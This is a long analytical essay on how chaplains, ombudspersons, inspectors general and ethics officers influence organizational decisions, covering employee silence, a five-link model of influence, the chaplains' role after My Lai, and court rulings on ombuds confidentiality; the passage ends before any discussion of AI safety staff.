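# Institutional conscience roles: how chaplains, ombudspersons, inspectors general and ethics officers influence decisions, and what would give AI safety staff real influence

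## What conscience roles are and how their influence can be judged

A conscience role is an office inside an organization whose duties include objecting when a decision looks wrong, unlawful or unsafe. Armies have chaplains, many employers have ombudspersons, government agencies have inspectors general and large companies have ethics officers. More recently, AI developers have hired safety staff with similar duties. People in these roles rarely make the decisions they object to. They have to influence the decision-maker, such as a commander, agency head, chief executive or board, through means that range from private advice to published investigations and, in some organizations, a formal power to stop an action.

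Offices of this kind differ in their independence, meaning how far the holder's appointment, pay, budget and removal are outside the control of the people the office scrutinizes. Of these, removal matters most. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress, cite the Supreme Court's remark that a subordinate official "must fear and, in the performance of his functions, obey" whoever has the power to remove him. Offices also differ in their access to facts, meaning whether they can obtain information, and their access to the decision, meaning whether they can get a hearing from the decision-maker in time. Independence and access both depend partly on the reporting line, which is the person or body that the office answers to and that sets its pay, budget and appraisal. An office can have plenty of independence and access and still achieve nothing,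 so its documented effect is a separate question. Documented effect means evidence that a decision differed from what it would have been without the role.

### The four offices

US military chaplains are uniformed clergy. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 1304.28* (2021), religious organizations endorse candidates, the military departments appoint them, and their duties include advising commands on religion, morals, ethics and morale. Chaplains therefore answer to both religious and military authorities, and Zeiger's *Why Does the US Military Have Chaplains?* describes them as answerable to the commander but accountable above all to God. William Waff, a retired major general who directs the Military Chaplains Association, wrote for the leadership society Omicron Delta Kappa that chaplains are the only officers who do not exercise command, and that their authority rests on their expertise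 and their sense of a unit's morale. In June 2026 the Army gave chaplains 90 days to remove rank insignia from some uniforms, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Army gives chaplains 90 days to remove rank insignia*. In October the Pentagon opened an Office of Religious Affairs that reports directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Stassis (2026), in *Pentagon launches Office of Religious Affairs, will report directly to Hegseth*.

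An organizational ombuds is an employee of the organization who advises people confidentially and informally on workplace concerns, without taking sides. The International Ombuds Association's *What Is an Organizational Ombuds?* describes the job as listening, helping people work out their options, and bringing a concern to decision-makers when the person who has it cannot or will not do so. The ombuds does not take part in formal investigations, issue findings, make binding decisions or keep records. A classical ombudsman, by contrast, is a public official, usually answerable to a legislature, who investigates complaints and publishes recommendations.

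Inspectors general audit and investigate US government agencies from within. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 established by statute, excluding those of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which work under different rules. The President appoints 35 of them with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other 35. They report to both the agency head and Congress. Most can read agency records, subpoena documents and publish what they find, but they cannot order an agency to change course.

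A corporate ethics officer, often titled chief compliance officer, runs the programs meant to keep a company within the law and its own ethical commitments. The company appoints the officer, who may report to the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), the chief executive or the board. *The Chief Compliance Officer* (The Practice, 2016) draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large US companies and concludes that "titles and reporting lines do not equate to power and influence". Even after a compliance officer is promoted to chief, the general counsel may have the larger department and remain the one the chief executive listens to.

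### Why hierarchies create them

Organizations need such offices partly because bad news usually does not reach superiors on its own. Psychologists call the general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect", and differences in rank make it worse. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews older studies in which subordinates played down negative information in reports to their superiors. People who hope for promotion and distrust their boss seem to do this most, although the studies do not all agree. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of employees at a large healthcare organization, calls this pattern the Hierarchical MUM Effect.

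Milliken and her co-authors then interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them, or 85 percent, recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. A fifth had kept quiet about a question of ethics or fairness. The reasons interviewees gave for silence included fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30 percent), fear of damaging relationships (27.5 percent), the feeling that speaking up would make no difference (25 percent) and fear of retaliation (22.5 percent). Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion, exclusion or loss of budget. The sample is small and came from part-time MBA classes, so the percentages are weak evidence about workers in general. The interviews are more useful for explaining how a label harms someone at work. The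 person loses trust, then invitations to discussions, then the cooperation of colleagues, and in the end the ability to do the job well. People can also stay silent about a problem that everyone knows about, and 26 of the 34 believed that co-workers saw the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it.

NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* starts its explanation of why employees stay silent with managers' wish to avoid embarrassment. Managers see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening than the same criticism from above, and they build structures and habits that keep it out. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarizes a laboratory experiment and two employee surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. People who felt powerless held back concerns, but less so when their supervisor was open to hearing them.

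Estimates of how many employees stay silent about misconduct vary between surveys. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69 percent of US employees who had seen misconduct said they reported it, and 44 percent of those asked about retaliation said they had suffered it, up from 22 percent in 2013. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from 98 companies in 58 countries, reports that half stay silent. The two surveys cover different populations, and Ethisphere sells services to the companies it measures, so the gap between them is not evidence of a trend.

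Whether fear or a sense of futility keeps more employees from reporting misconduct is unsettled. The law firm Outten & Golden, which has a whistleblower practice, cites a survey in which 59 percent of those who would not report misconduct named fear of retaliation. SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, points to research suggesting that apathy may be the more common cause. The question matters for the design of conscience roles because confidentiality helps employees who fear retaliation but not those who expect reporting to achieve nothing.

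A conscience role works on both problems by making objection somebody's job. A worried employee can tell someone other than the boss, and the person who carries the message upward is doing a duty, so is harder to dismiss as a malcontent. Dismissal is still far from impossible, because the label can move from the individual to the office. The Practice quotes one compliance officer as saying that "compliance is the world's longest four-letter word", and others complained that colleagues were afraid to invite them to meetings.

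### Five links between a concern and a changed decision

For an objection to have a lasting effect, five things have to happen in order. The objection must reach the office, and the person who holds the office must judge it sound. It must then reach the decision-maker while the decision is still open, and the decision-maker must alter the decision because of it. Finally, the change must survive the next budget or a change of commander.

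Give each link a probability, counted only over the cases in which every earlier link has held. The chance that a concern ends in a lasting change is then the product of the five:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The figures below are invented for illustration. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 5.0 percent. The last column shows the overall chance if that link alone improves by 0.1.

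| Link | Invented probability | Overall chance if this link rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern reaches the office | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| Holder judges it sound | 0.8 | 5.7% |
| It reaches the decision-maker in time | 0.9 | 5.6% |
| It alters the decision | 0.2 | 7.6% |
| The change lasts | 0.7 | 5.8% |

If a company with these figures built a perfect route to the chief executive, raising the third link from 0.9 to 1, the total would rise by about half a percentage point. Raising the fourth link by the same 0.1 would add two and a half points. The gain from improving one link equals the improvement multiplied by the product of the other four, and that product is largest for the weakest link. As long as decision-makers act on only a fifth of the sound objections they hear, the total cannot exceed 20 percent, even if every other link is perfect.

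An ombuds's promise of confidentiality affects the first link, and an inspector general's right to read agency records affects the second. US law supports the third through what officials call the seven-day letter. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Inspectors general also help with the fifth link by publishing summaries of their work twice a year, which include recommendations that have not been carried out.

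A second audience can strengthen the fourth link. Suppose an official whose agency head refuses can take the same objection to a legislature, and that each has a 0.2 chance of acting on it. If the two responses are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and the total rises from 5.0 to 9.1 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since whatever led the agency head to refuse may well lead the legislature to refuse too.

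The links also affect one another. If employees see that objections get results, fewer will think it pointless to come forward. Doubling the fourth link to 0.4 would double the total to 10.1 percent, and if it also drew in more concerns and raised the first link to 0.6, the total would be 12.1 percent. A change that strengthens one link can also weaken another. The Practice argues that moving compliance out of the legal department may shut its staff out of important conversations, though it offers this as a hypothesis from interviews with people not chosen at random. If the move raised the second link to 0.9, because the holder judged more freely, but cut the third to 0.6, because news arrived late, the total would fall to 3.8 percent. That possibility is still a good reason not to assume that independence only helps.

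### Why influence is hard to measure

The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of an office's recommendations that the decision-maker agrees to. It can be very misleading as a measure of influence, because it counts recommendations the organization would have adopted anyway. Suppose an office makes 100 recommendations and 90 are accepted, but 85 of those would have been adopted anyway because managers had already planned them or the law was about to require them. The office has changed five decisions. Suppose a more combative office also makes 100 recommendations and only 30 are accepted, of which 10 would have been adopted anyway. That office has changed 20 decisions, four times as many. An office can also raise its acceptance rate by recommending what managers already intend to do.

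Research on a related institution shows that whether government accepts a recommendation depends partly on how much change it asks for. Meg Russell of University College London led a study of select committees, the groups of UK House of Commons members that examine government departments. The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* reports that government accepted around 40 percent of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. But around 40 percent of recommendations asked only for a small change or for existing policy to continue, and government accepted small requests more readily. About a third of the recommendations for significant change succeeded, and ministers might have made some of those changes without prompting. In more than 50 interviews, the researchers also found seven other kinds of influence that counting recommendations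 would miss, including "generating fear".

That kind of fear is deterrence, and it leaves almost no record. A manager who expects the inspector general to read a contract drops the doubtful clause before anyone sees it. No complaint or report follows, so an office that deters well can look idle. In this case the acceptance rate understates the office's influence, whereas it overstated influence in the example of the 90 recommendations, and there is no general way to tell which error is larger.

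Confidential offices also have difficulty showing their influence. When an ombuds persuades a department head to withdraw an unfair order, the ombuds issues no finding and keeps no file, and the department head will probably present the reversal as his own idea. Publicizing the success could expose the person who brought the complaint. Chaplains who counsel commanders in private have much the same problem.

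The cases that reach the public are a skewed sample. People who resign in protest give interviews and write memoirs, while those who won the argument stay in their jobs and say nothing. Judging only from resignations, one would conclude that conscience roles always fail. Institutional histories and professional associations have the opposite bias because they collect successes.

### Ranking the evidence

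A randomized trial gives the strongest evidence of effect. Researchers decide by lottery which units get an office, or a particular power, and compare what the units do. The lottery ensures that the two groups differ only by chance before the trial starts. Few governments or companies will assign inspectors general by lottery, so trials usually test something narrower. The experiment by Morrison, See and Pan, for instance, concerns willingness to speak up, the first of the five links, and does not show whether anyone's decision changed.

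The next method is statistical comparison of organizations with and without an office, or of the same organizations before and after they create one. Its main weakness is that organizations do not acquire these offices at random. The Practice reports a general counsel's remark that several of the early companies set up compliance departments as part of resolving "a major mishap or high-profile problem". A simple comparison could therefore find more misconduct where there are more compliance officers and wrongly suggest that the officers caused it. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between companies that they have measured.

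A traced case follows a single decision through documents and witnesses. A good one establishes what the decision-maker intended, when the objection arrived, what changed afterwards and who else was pressing for the same thing. Zeiger credits Navy chaplains' protests with ending the flogging of sailors in 1850, but does not trace how the protests reached the decision-makers or weigh the other pressures on them. Until someone supplies those steps, the claim is an assertion of influence and ranks below a traced case. Even a thoroughly traced case proves only that an office can change a decision, not how often it does, because writers pick cases for their drama.

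Surveys of office-holders rank last as evidence of influence. KPMG (2026) surveyed 725 chief ethics and compliance officers. Their answers are a reasonable guide to the pressures they feel, but poor evidence of whether they change decisions, because they have a stake in appearing influential and cannot observe what their employers would have done without them. Testimony against the speaker's interest deserves somewhat more weight, as when compliance officers admit that colleagues leave them out of meetings.

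## Personal advice to the commander: military chaplains

US military chaplains do not exercise command and cannot block an order, so a chaplain who thinks the commander is about to do something wrong has to persuade him not to. It helps that chaplains have an officer's rank, a seat on the commander's staff, the backing of a religious body outside the government and a legal privilege that protects what people tell them in confidence.

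### Access without command

Under the U.S. Army's manual on how chaplains should advise their own units, *Religious Support and Internal Advisement* (2017), a chaplain serves on the personal staff of every commander from battalion level upward. A chief of staff or executive officer supervises the chaplain's daily work, but the chaplain may go straight to the commander when necessary, and may also go directly to the commanders of smaller units that have no chaplain. Chaplains can also talk to people of every rank without anyone asking why they are there.

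Chaplains need endorsement from a religious organization because the First Amendment bars the government from setting up religious authorities of its own. Endorsement gives them only limited independence, since the government still pays them, and senior officers influence their promotion.

Responsibility for a unit's moral conduct stays with the commander. In *It's A Dirty Job* (2000), Herbert Strange, an Army chaplain who taught ethics to officers, quoted the 1998 regulation, which required commanders to "establish and maintain a climate of high moral and ethical standards" but chaplains only to advise. Strange argued that the chaplain should not be the commander's only moral adviser, and that every soldier should be ready to speak up. The arrangement makes it clear who is to blame when a commander ignores good advice, but it gives the chaplain no authority to insist.

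### What the privilege protects

Military Rule of Evidence 503 protects a conversation with a chaplain if it is a formal act of religion or a matter of conscience and the speaker means it to stay confidential. Nobody can compel the chaplain to reveal it without the speaker's consent. The U.S. Army treats this protection as absolute. It covers admissions of past crimes, threats to national security and even a stated plan to commit a crime, which a lawyer's privilege may not cover. The protection applies only to one-to-one conversations, so what a chaplain hears in a staff meeting is not privileged.

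A commander can therefore admit doubts to a chaplain that he would hide from his deputy. In *The Chaplain as Faithful Steward of The Army Ethic*, a paper for a 2026 military ethics symposium, Demmon argues that voicing the same doubts to a colleague or military lawyer could look like the first step towards refusing an order. Soldiers can also tell a chaplain what their unit is doing without putting their names to an accusation.

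Confidentiality makes people more likely to bring concerns to a chaplain, but it also limits what the chaplain can do with them, because the privilege belongs to the person who confides. If a soldier describes the killing of prisoners and refuses to let the chaplain repeat it, the chaplain may be unable to report the crime. Army guidance allows chaplains to pass on a general concern if nobody could work out the source. But a commander can easily dismiss a vague warning from an unnamed person, and the chaplain may have no way to corroborate it. If the commander confides a plan to break the law, the chaplain can do little except try to talk him out of it.

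### From noticing a problem to briefing the commander

The Army calls this work internal advisement. Suppose, for example, that a chaplain begins to suspect that guards are beating detainees.

Chaplains first gather information. Army guidance encourages them to visit barracks, guard towers, aid stations and detention facilities, and to talk regularly with commanders and sergeants. They can also use surveys of unit morale, military police records and, with the command's agreement, inspectors' reports. Chaplains who lack the security clearance for certain places or subjects should arrange for a chaplain who has it.

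Next, the chaplain has to judge whether the problem is real and serious enough to raise. The manual cautions against generalizing from the few people who come for counseling. A rise in marital trouble, for instance, may have more to do with the holidays than with the unit's leadership. Chaplains judge conduct by the Army Ethic, the laws, values and beliefs that should guide the Army's members. They should advise the commander immediately about repeated violations of the rules on using force. In harder cases, they can ask what a person of good character would do, which rules apply and which choice would do the most good.

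The third step is to choose whom to tell. Beatings could lead to criminal charges, so the chaplain would probably see the commander alone. For a less serious matter, the chaplain might do better to approach a deputy, a senior sergeant or the officer in charge of the section concerned.

Before confronting a commander, a chaplain can consult lawyers or medical staff, or ask a more senior chaplain to do it instead. If someone outside the chaplaincy gives the advice, the chaplain remains responsible for checking what happens. Chaplains should normally bring a recommendation, but they should not hold back an urgent warning just because they have no solution.

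A chaplain may advise the commander in a formal briefing, with alternatives, a recommendation and a document ready to sign. On a sensitive matter, a private conversation is more likely. The chaplain first listens to find out whether the commander cares most about duty, his soldiers, his faith or his career, and then makes the case in those terms. The U.S. Army also expects chaplains to confront superiors forcefully when necessary, and accepts that they may suffer personally for it.

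After a formal briefing, the chaplain records the recommendation and whether the commander approved, rejected or modified it. The procedure does not require the commander to explain a refusal. These records would be useful to anyone studying chaplains' influence, although they would leave out the most sensitive conversations.

Under the manual, chaplains may discuss the ethics of choosing targets, but because they are noncombatants, they may not propose targets or advise on whether a particular building belongs on a target list or a list of protected sites. They can therefore question the principles behind a strike more easily than the strike itself.

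### What commanders and chaplains report

There appears to be no study of how often a chaplain's advice changes a commander's decision. The available surveys cover what commanders want from chaplains and how chaplains see their own position.

*The Commander's Perspective on the Role of the Chaplain* (Breland, 1987) reports a survey of 211 former battalion commanders at the US Army War College, 126 of whom replied. Breland counted an item as strongly supported if at least 60 percent strongly agreed and at least 90 percent agreed overall. Advice on religion, morale and emotional problems met this test, with 95 to 97 percent agreement. Advice on ethical matters did not, although it did not meet his test for a negative response either. These commanders seem to have wanted chaplains to advise them on religion and morale more than to criticize their decisions.

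The survey has clear weaknesses as evidence of influence. Breland was a chaplain, and respondents gave their War College box numbers, so they may have answered politely. He asked what chaplains should do, not whether anyone had sought ethical advice or acted on it.

In *The Military Chaplaincy*, Vickers surveyed a random sample of the Army's 1,470 chaplains in 1984 and received 637 replies, a response rate of 73 percent. He concluded from these that 82.2 percent felt some conflict between being clergy and being officers. Most said they coped through reflection, advice from others, spiritual resources or some mixture of these. Only 13.3 percent said confrontation worked best for them. Lieutenants and captains felt less free to speak out than majors and lieutenant colonels. That is a problem for the Army's design, because new chaplains often start in battalions, close to the soldiers who see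 misconduct first.

Official accounts of the chaplaincy are more confident. In Blankenship's Air University article *Where Commanders Turn When Decisions Carry Human Consequence*, the head of the Air Force Chaplain Corps College says that chaplains' quiet conversations "shape outcomes in meaningful ways". The article gives no example of a decision that changed.

### The My Lai report

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers began killing civilians in Son My, a Vietnamese village that included the hamlet known as My Lai. In November 1969, the U.S. Army's civilian and military chiefs asked Lieutenant General William Peers to examine how the Army had first investigated the events. In the findings of his *Peers Inquiry*, reproduced on the website Famous Trials, he put the number of dead at no fewer than 175 and possibly more than 400.

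Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had seen the killings, complained through his chain of command the same day. His superior, Major Frederic Watke, took the complaint to the commander of the task force that Thompson was accusing. A weakened version took almost 24 hours to reach the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster. Koster gave the investigation to Colonel Oran Henderson, who commanded the brigade responsible. Peers concluded that Henderson did not really investigate and lied to his superiors about it.

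Thompson also told Captain Carl Creswell, the chaplain of the division's artillery, soon after the killings, according to the Peers report's chapter on the concealment, also on Famous Trials. Creswell took the story to Lieutenant Colonel Francis Lewis, the division's senior chaplain, but did not inform his own commander. Lewis made some inquiries, which Peers called futile, and then let the matter drop without seriously trying to bring it to his superiors.

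Creswell thought the concern serious enough to take to Lewis, a senior colleague, but the chaplains did not get it to Koster, the commander. Although the killings were over by then, Koster still had to decide whether to order an honest investigation and whether to inform higher headquarters. Lewis's position let him reach Koster without going through the officers Thompson had accused.

Using this route might not have changed anything. Koster already had a diluted version of Thompson's complaint. A chaplain could have told him how serious the original was, but the information would have come from the same witness. Peers also found that Koster and his deputy disbelieved later reports that contradicted their existing views, so a warning from Lewis might have failed too. But Peers was convinced that any serious questioning of the witnesses would have brought out the truth, since many were eager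 to talk. Koster would only have had to send someone other than Henderson to question them.

The rules of the time made the chaplains' silence more harmful. Soldiers were told to report war crimes to their commanding officer, but had no clear guidance on what to do if that officer was involved. A chaplain was one of the few other people they could report to. Peers put both chaplains on his list of 28 officers he suspected of failing in their duty or of worse.

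Creswell's choice to report only within the chaplaincy seems to have been common. Mil-Historicus (2014), a history blog, cites a 1960s study of 73 chaplains described in Joanna Bourke's book *An Intimate History of Killing*. Forty-six, or 63 percent, indicated that they would report atrocities only within the chaplains' branch. Another seven would complain only to the commanding officer of the soldiers involved. The figures are second-hand and record what chaplains said they would do, but they suggest that the failure at My Lai had a cause beyond the character of two men. A chaplain who tells a senior chaplain may feel he has reported the matter, even though nobody with authority over it has heard.

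### Looking for a success

The chaplaincy's supporters have not documented any success nearly as carefully as Peers documented this failure. Zeiger credits chaplains with ending flogging in the Navy, but even if he is right, this is a weak example of personal advice. Congress ended flogging by law, so the chaplains' influence would have come through public campaigning rather than private talks with ships' captains.

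A case in Neil Parker's doctoral thesis, *With All Due Respect, Sir* (2014), shows how a chaplain can come to be present before a decision is made. Parker, a Canadian military chaplain, served with a Canadian field hospital in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The hospital's scans showed that some patients were in early pregnancy, and many of these women begged for abortions. The staff had a duty to provide care equivalent to that in Canada, and some doctors believed this included abortion. Haitian law prohibited abortion, although unsafe abortions were common there, and the hospital had no policy on the question.

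The issue became urgent when a mother of three learned in an open ward that she was pregnant and began to weep. A young medical assistant assured her that the doctors could take care of it. The woman, a devout Catholic, grabbed the chaplain, who was there as a translator, and prayed aloud. Parker asks whether a chaplain in that position should only comfort the patient or should also advise the commander on hospital policy. He presents the case to show how complicated such advice is, and does not offer his own response as a model. The case is good evidence that chaplains can encounter a problem before anyone has written a report, but it does not show that the chaplain's advice changed what the hospital did.

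Canada's formal arrangements resemble those of the United States. Its chaplains come from civilian religious bodies, answer to both their faith and the military, and have a duty to advise commanders on ethical issues. Parker found that their training did not match this duty. At a 2013 ethics course for 14 chaplains, two-thirds said they had less ethics training than civilian clergy, and the average was one course. Some new chaplains saw themselves as moral watchdogs, while others avoided taking any ethical position. Good access to the commander is of limited use if the chaplain cannot recognize a bad decision or explain to a secular officer why it is wrong.

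Parker considered surveying chaplains and commanders about ethical advice but gave up the idea, partly because two separate ethics reviews would have been hard to complete while the military kept moving him. He also came to doubt that the answers would mean much, since a commander who says his chaplain gives good advice may mean that the advice was wise or only that he liked hearing it.

### Whether belonging helps or silences

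Critics think chaplains depend too heavily on the people they advise. Vickers reviews several who argue that clergy cannot challenge the military while they wear its uniform, take its pay and rely on senior officers for promotion. One former Navy chaplain claimed that those who rise are those who compromise. Appraisals could plausibly reward such compromise. A former commander told Breland that the executive officer, the unit's second in command, usually rated the chaplain. The Army also required a senior chaplain to take part in the rating, which should have given some protection. But commanders had mixed feelings about the senior chaplains' authority, and 35 percent agreed that it led to strained relationships and conflicting demands.

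The pressure also affects what advice is acceptable. Under the 2017 manual, any personal convictions chaplains bring to their advice must be consistent with the unit's mission and the intentions of higher commanders. Within those limits, a chaplain can easily tell a commander that beating prisoners violates the Army's own values, but would find it much harder to argue that the operation itself is wrong.

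Defenders reply that commanders listen to chaplains because chaplains are insiders. They argue that an outsider could speak more freely but would hear less and understand less of what he heard. One of Breland's respondents compared three chaplains who had served under him. Two drove around handing out candy and offering platitudes. The third walked with the troops until he was exhausted, and he was the only one who knew what was going on in the unit and whom the commander trusted. Demmon similarly argues that only the chaplain both shares the unit's life and offers complete confidentiality.

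Both sides can be right, since the closeness that gives a chaplain access to a commander may also make him reluctant to say something unwelcome. Their deeper disagreement is about what the trust is for. Demmon is mainly concerned with orders that are "lawful but awful", and he wants chaplains to help commanders find the courage to carry them out with their integrity intact. That may spare a commander much anguish, but the order still goes ahead, so the conversation achieves nothing by the standard of documented effect. Gordon Zahn, who studied chaplains in Britain's Royal Air Force, thought the military often treated them as a kind of "moral insurance", which comes close to describing a chaplain who only reconciles commanders to their orders.

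### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has begun to reshape the US chaplaincy. In a December 2025 video message, he announced that the Army would drop its Spiritual Fitness Guide and complained that many people had come to see chaplains as therapists instead of ministers. Demmon cites a public message from Hegseth as an invitation for chaplains to speak about the military's professional ethic.

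The Army's June 2026 order to remove rank insignia from some chaplains' uniforms revives an old dispute. Vickers recounts that the first Chief of Chaplains lost his post in 1918 after opposing a similar order. Critics have long argued that rank discourages enlisted soldiers from talking to chaplains. Most chaplains in Vickers's survey did not think rank got in their way, but the critics' concern is how enlisted soldiers see it. If the critics are right, removing the insignia could make some soldiers more willing to talk, though it does not change who writes a chaplain's appraisal.

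The new Office of Religious Affairs could matter more because it reports directly to Hegseth. That might give chaplains' concerns a shorter route to the top of the Pentagon, but it could equally bring chaplains under closer political direction. There is no evidence yet of which will happen. Demmon, who wants chaplains to play a larger part in advising commanders, warns that they would lose their value to commanders if partisan interests co-opted them.

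## Confidential listening and informal pressure: ombudspersons

Like a military chaplain, an organizational ombuds offers people a confidential conversation with someone outside the chain of command. The ombuds then has to get managers to act without exposing anyone. A classical ombudsman, by contrast, publishes his conclusions, so officials who ignore him have to do so publicly.

Some companies give the title "ombudsman" to compliance officers who take formal reports. An employee who confides in one of them may start an official process without meaning to.

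### The four standards

Organizational ombuds work to four standards: independence, neutrality, informality and confidentiality. Mary Rowe, who started at MIT in 1973 as one of the first organizational ombuds, and the ombuds Bruce MacAllister argue that none of the four works without the others. *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds* (Rowe and MacAllister, 2025) defines independence as standing outside ordinary management and reporting to the highest possible authority. In January 2026, the International Ombuds Association proposed a revision that would have the ombuds report to the highest level "needed to ensure the program's independence", which would give employers more room to choose a lower level.

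The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges states to adopt a model law on organizational ombuds. The law would let the ombuds control the office's budget and have a separate lawyer when the employer's interests conflict with the office's. But the employer would still choose and pay the ombuds. The model law also has no rule on who may dismiss the ombuds, so one who followed every standard could still lose the job for upsetting the chief executive.

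Neutrality means the ombuds does not take sides or press for a particular outcome. The IOA (2020) renamed this standard "impartiality", partly because many ombuds thought "neutrality" sounded passive. Rowe and MacAllister say that ombuds are not neutral about the law or ethics and may argue for a fair process. The standard still makes the ombuds unusual among conscience roles, because he can tell a chief executive that staff fear a planned product launch is unsafe but cannot campaign to stop it.

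Informality keeps the ombuds out of investigations, grievances and management decisions. It was the last of the four principles to be recognized. Ella Wheaton, then an ombuds at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it because she saw that formal duties would make the other three impossible to keep. An ombuds who investigated complaints, for example, would need case files, which managers and lawyers would ask to see.

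Confidentiality covers what visitors say and the fact that they came. The main exception is an imminent risk of serious harm, and only the ombuds decides whether that risk exists. Some laws also require disclosure, for instance of child abuse. Otherwise the ombuds needs the visitor's permission to pass anything on, and may decline even with permission.

### From one call to a warning that names nobody

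Suppose a technician at a manufacturer calls the ombuds because her supervisor has told her to backdate inspection records. The ombuds first explains what he can and cannot keep confidential. He then asks enough to judge whether anyone is in immediate danger. If machines are running without inspections, he may have to break the confidence. In this case the inspections took place, but late.

The ombuds next goes through the technician's options. She could file a formal complaint, call the company hotline or talk to a more senior manager, and he could help her prepare. She could also slip a sealed, anonymous letter under his door, which he would deliver unopened so that the manager gets a detailed account without the ombuds becoming a party to the case. She is too frightened to do any of these, and asks him not to act on her call.

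Over the next month, two employees at other plants call about the same practice. The ombuds can now raise the problem without identifying any of the three callers. In *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful* (2023), Rowe calls this a generic approach because it addresses an issue without naming anyone. The ombuds might suggest that the compliance office check inspection dates at every plant in its next routine audit. If the auditors find backdated records, the company has its own evidence and can discipline people without knowing that anyone called.

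The ombuds leaves the remedy to managers. He may suggest options, such as collecting more data or consulting staff about a new procedure. But Rowe and MacAllister warn him against writing the definitive draft of a policy, because he would then have a stake in it, and employees who disliked the policy could no longer treat him as neutral.

MWI, a company that provides ombuds services, compares the ombuds to a "smoke detector" that alerts the departments able to put out the fire. Such warnings work best when many people share a problem and it leaves traces. If only four people know about a fraud, even a vague warning could expose the caller. Waiting for a second or third caller protects the first, but by then managers may already have made the decision that worried her.

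### What the office gives up

Under the Bar Association's model law, an ombuds office would create no permanent records of confidential information and would promptly destroy its working notes. It could count the issues people raise, as long as nobody could identify a visitor from the counts. Destroying notes protects visitors, but an employee who later needs to prove that she raised a concern will find no record of it at the office.

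The ombuds also cannot compel anyone to do anything. The model law would entitle him to the information he needs for his informal role, and the Bar Association's commentary gives staff turnover and pay ranges as examples. But the law provides no penalty for a manager who refuses to share it.

Employees are probably most likely to misunderstand the rule on legal notice. If a worker reports harassment to someone with authority to deal with it, a court may treat the employer as knowing about it and having a duty to respond. Telling a properly structured ombuds office does not have that effect, except when the ombuds works in a school for children. The worker may think she has notified the company when legally she has not. The chaplain who passed on the My Lai story only to a senior chaplain made a similar mistake, but here the employer has designed the office to work this way. The ombuds therefore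 needs to explain the rule at the start and tell visitors where they can give formal notice.

A California lawsuit shows how little an ombudsman may do for a visitor. Dan Gazzano, a groundskeeper at Stanford University, told the university's ombudsman that a former union president with an embezzlement conviction was still advising the union. By Gazzano's account, the ombudsman declined to take the matter further, so Gazzano wrote to the US Department of Labor. Stanford dismissed him in January 2012, allegedly for uncouth language, and he sued, claiming the real reason was his whistleblowing. The profession's standards give an ombudsman discretion to decline a matter in the way Gazzano described.

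### Whether courts protect the confidence

Ombuds claim a legal privilege to refuse to reveal in court what people have told them. Unlike the chaplain's privilege, which belongs to the person who confides, this one would belong to the ombuds, so the person who confides could not waive it. Federal courts can recognize new privileges under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the usual test, they consider whether the speaker expected secrecy, whether the relationship depends on it, whether society values the relationship and whether disclosure would do more harm than good.

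The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas won a legal privilege for what employees told its ombudsman in confidence, then lost it. The ombudsman, Therese Clemente, asked a federal court in Missouri to keep both sides in a lawsuit from obtaining those conversations. Magistrate Judge David Noce agreed in *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), reasoning that without strict confidentiality her office would be just one more place to air complaints.

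Frank Carman, a manager laid off in October 1992, later sued the company for age discrimination and asked for Clemente's notes about him and about layoffs in his division. The trial court denied the request and later ruled for the company. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997). Chief Judge Richard Arnold, who wrote the opinion, accepted that ombuds are useful if they settle disputes cheaply and fairly, but found that McDonnell Douglas had offered no evidence that they do this better than other methods. Its ombudsman's office had received about 4,800 communications since 1985, but nobody had explained the significance of that number.

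Arnold also doubted that a privilege would make employees more willing to talk. An ombuds can promise not to tell management what employees say, even without a privilege. He argued that employees' greatest fear is that the ombuds is on the company's side and will repeat everything to their bosses, and that a rule about evidence in lawsuits does not remove that fear. He conceded that managers would probably be less willing to share damaging information without a privilege, but saw no reason to think they had confessed much to ombuds before.

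His account of what employees fear was a guess. The Bar Association makes the opposite guess, that people will speak more freely if the law protects what they say. Neither offers data. Arnold's side won because courts presume that evidence should be available, and whoever wants a new privilege has to justify it.

Most federal courts that have considered the question have also refused to recognize an ombuds privilege, according to the Northern District of California's *Gazzano v. Stanford University*, a 2013 ruling in the groundskeeper's case. Gazzano wanted only his own communications with the ombudsman, which Stanford tried to withhold. The judge ordered Stanford to hand them over and thought any such privilege should probably belong to the employee. In both *Carman* and *Gazzano*, an employer used the ombuds's promise of confidentiality against an employee.

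The Bar Association acknowledges that claiming the privilege can be difficult, which is one reason for its model law. Its ombuds committee planned a meeting in March 2026 on how to get state legislatures to pass the model law, according to Ombuds Blog's *ABA Ombuds Committee Signals Pivot to State Legislative Strategy* (2026). Even if states passed it, federal courts would apply federal privilege law to claims under federal statutes, so a worker who sued under the federal age discrimination act, as Carman did, might still be able to obtain the ombuds's notes.

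### What ombuds report about their own work

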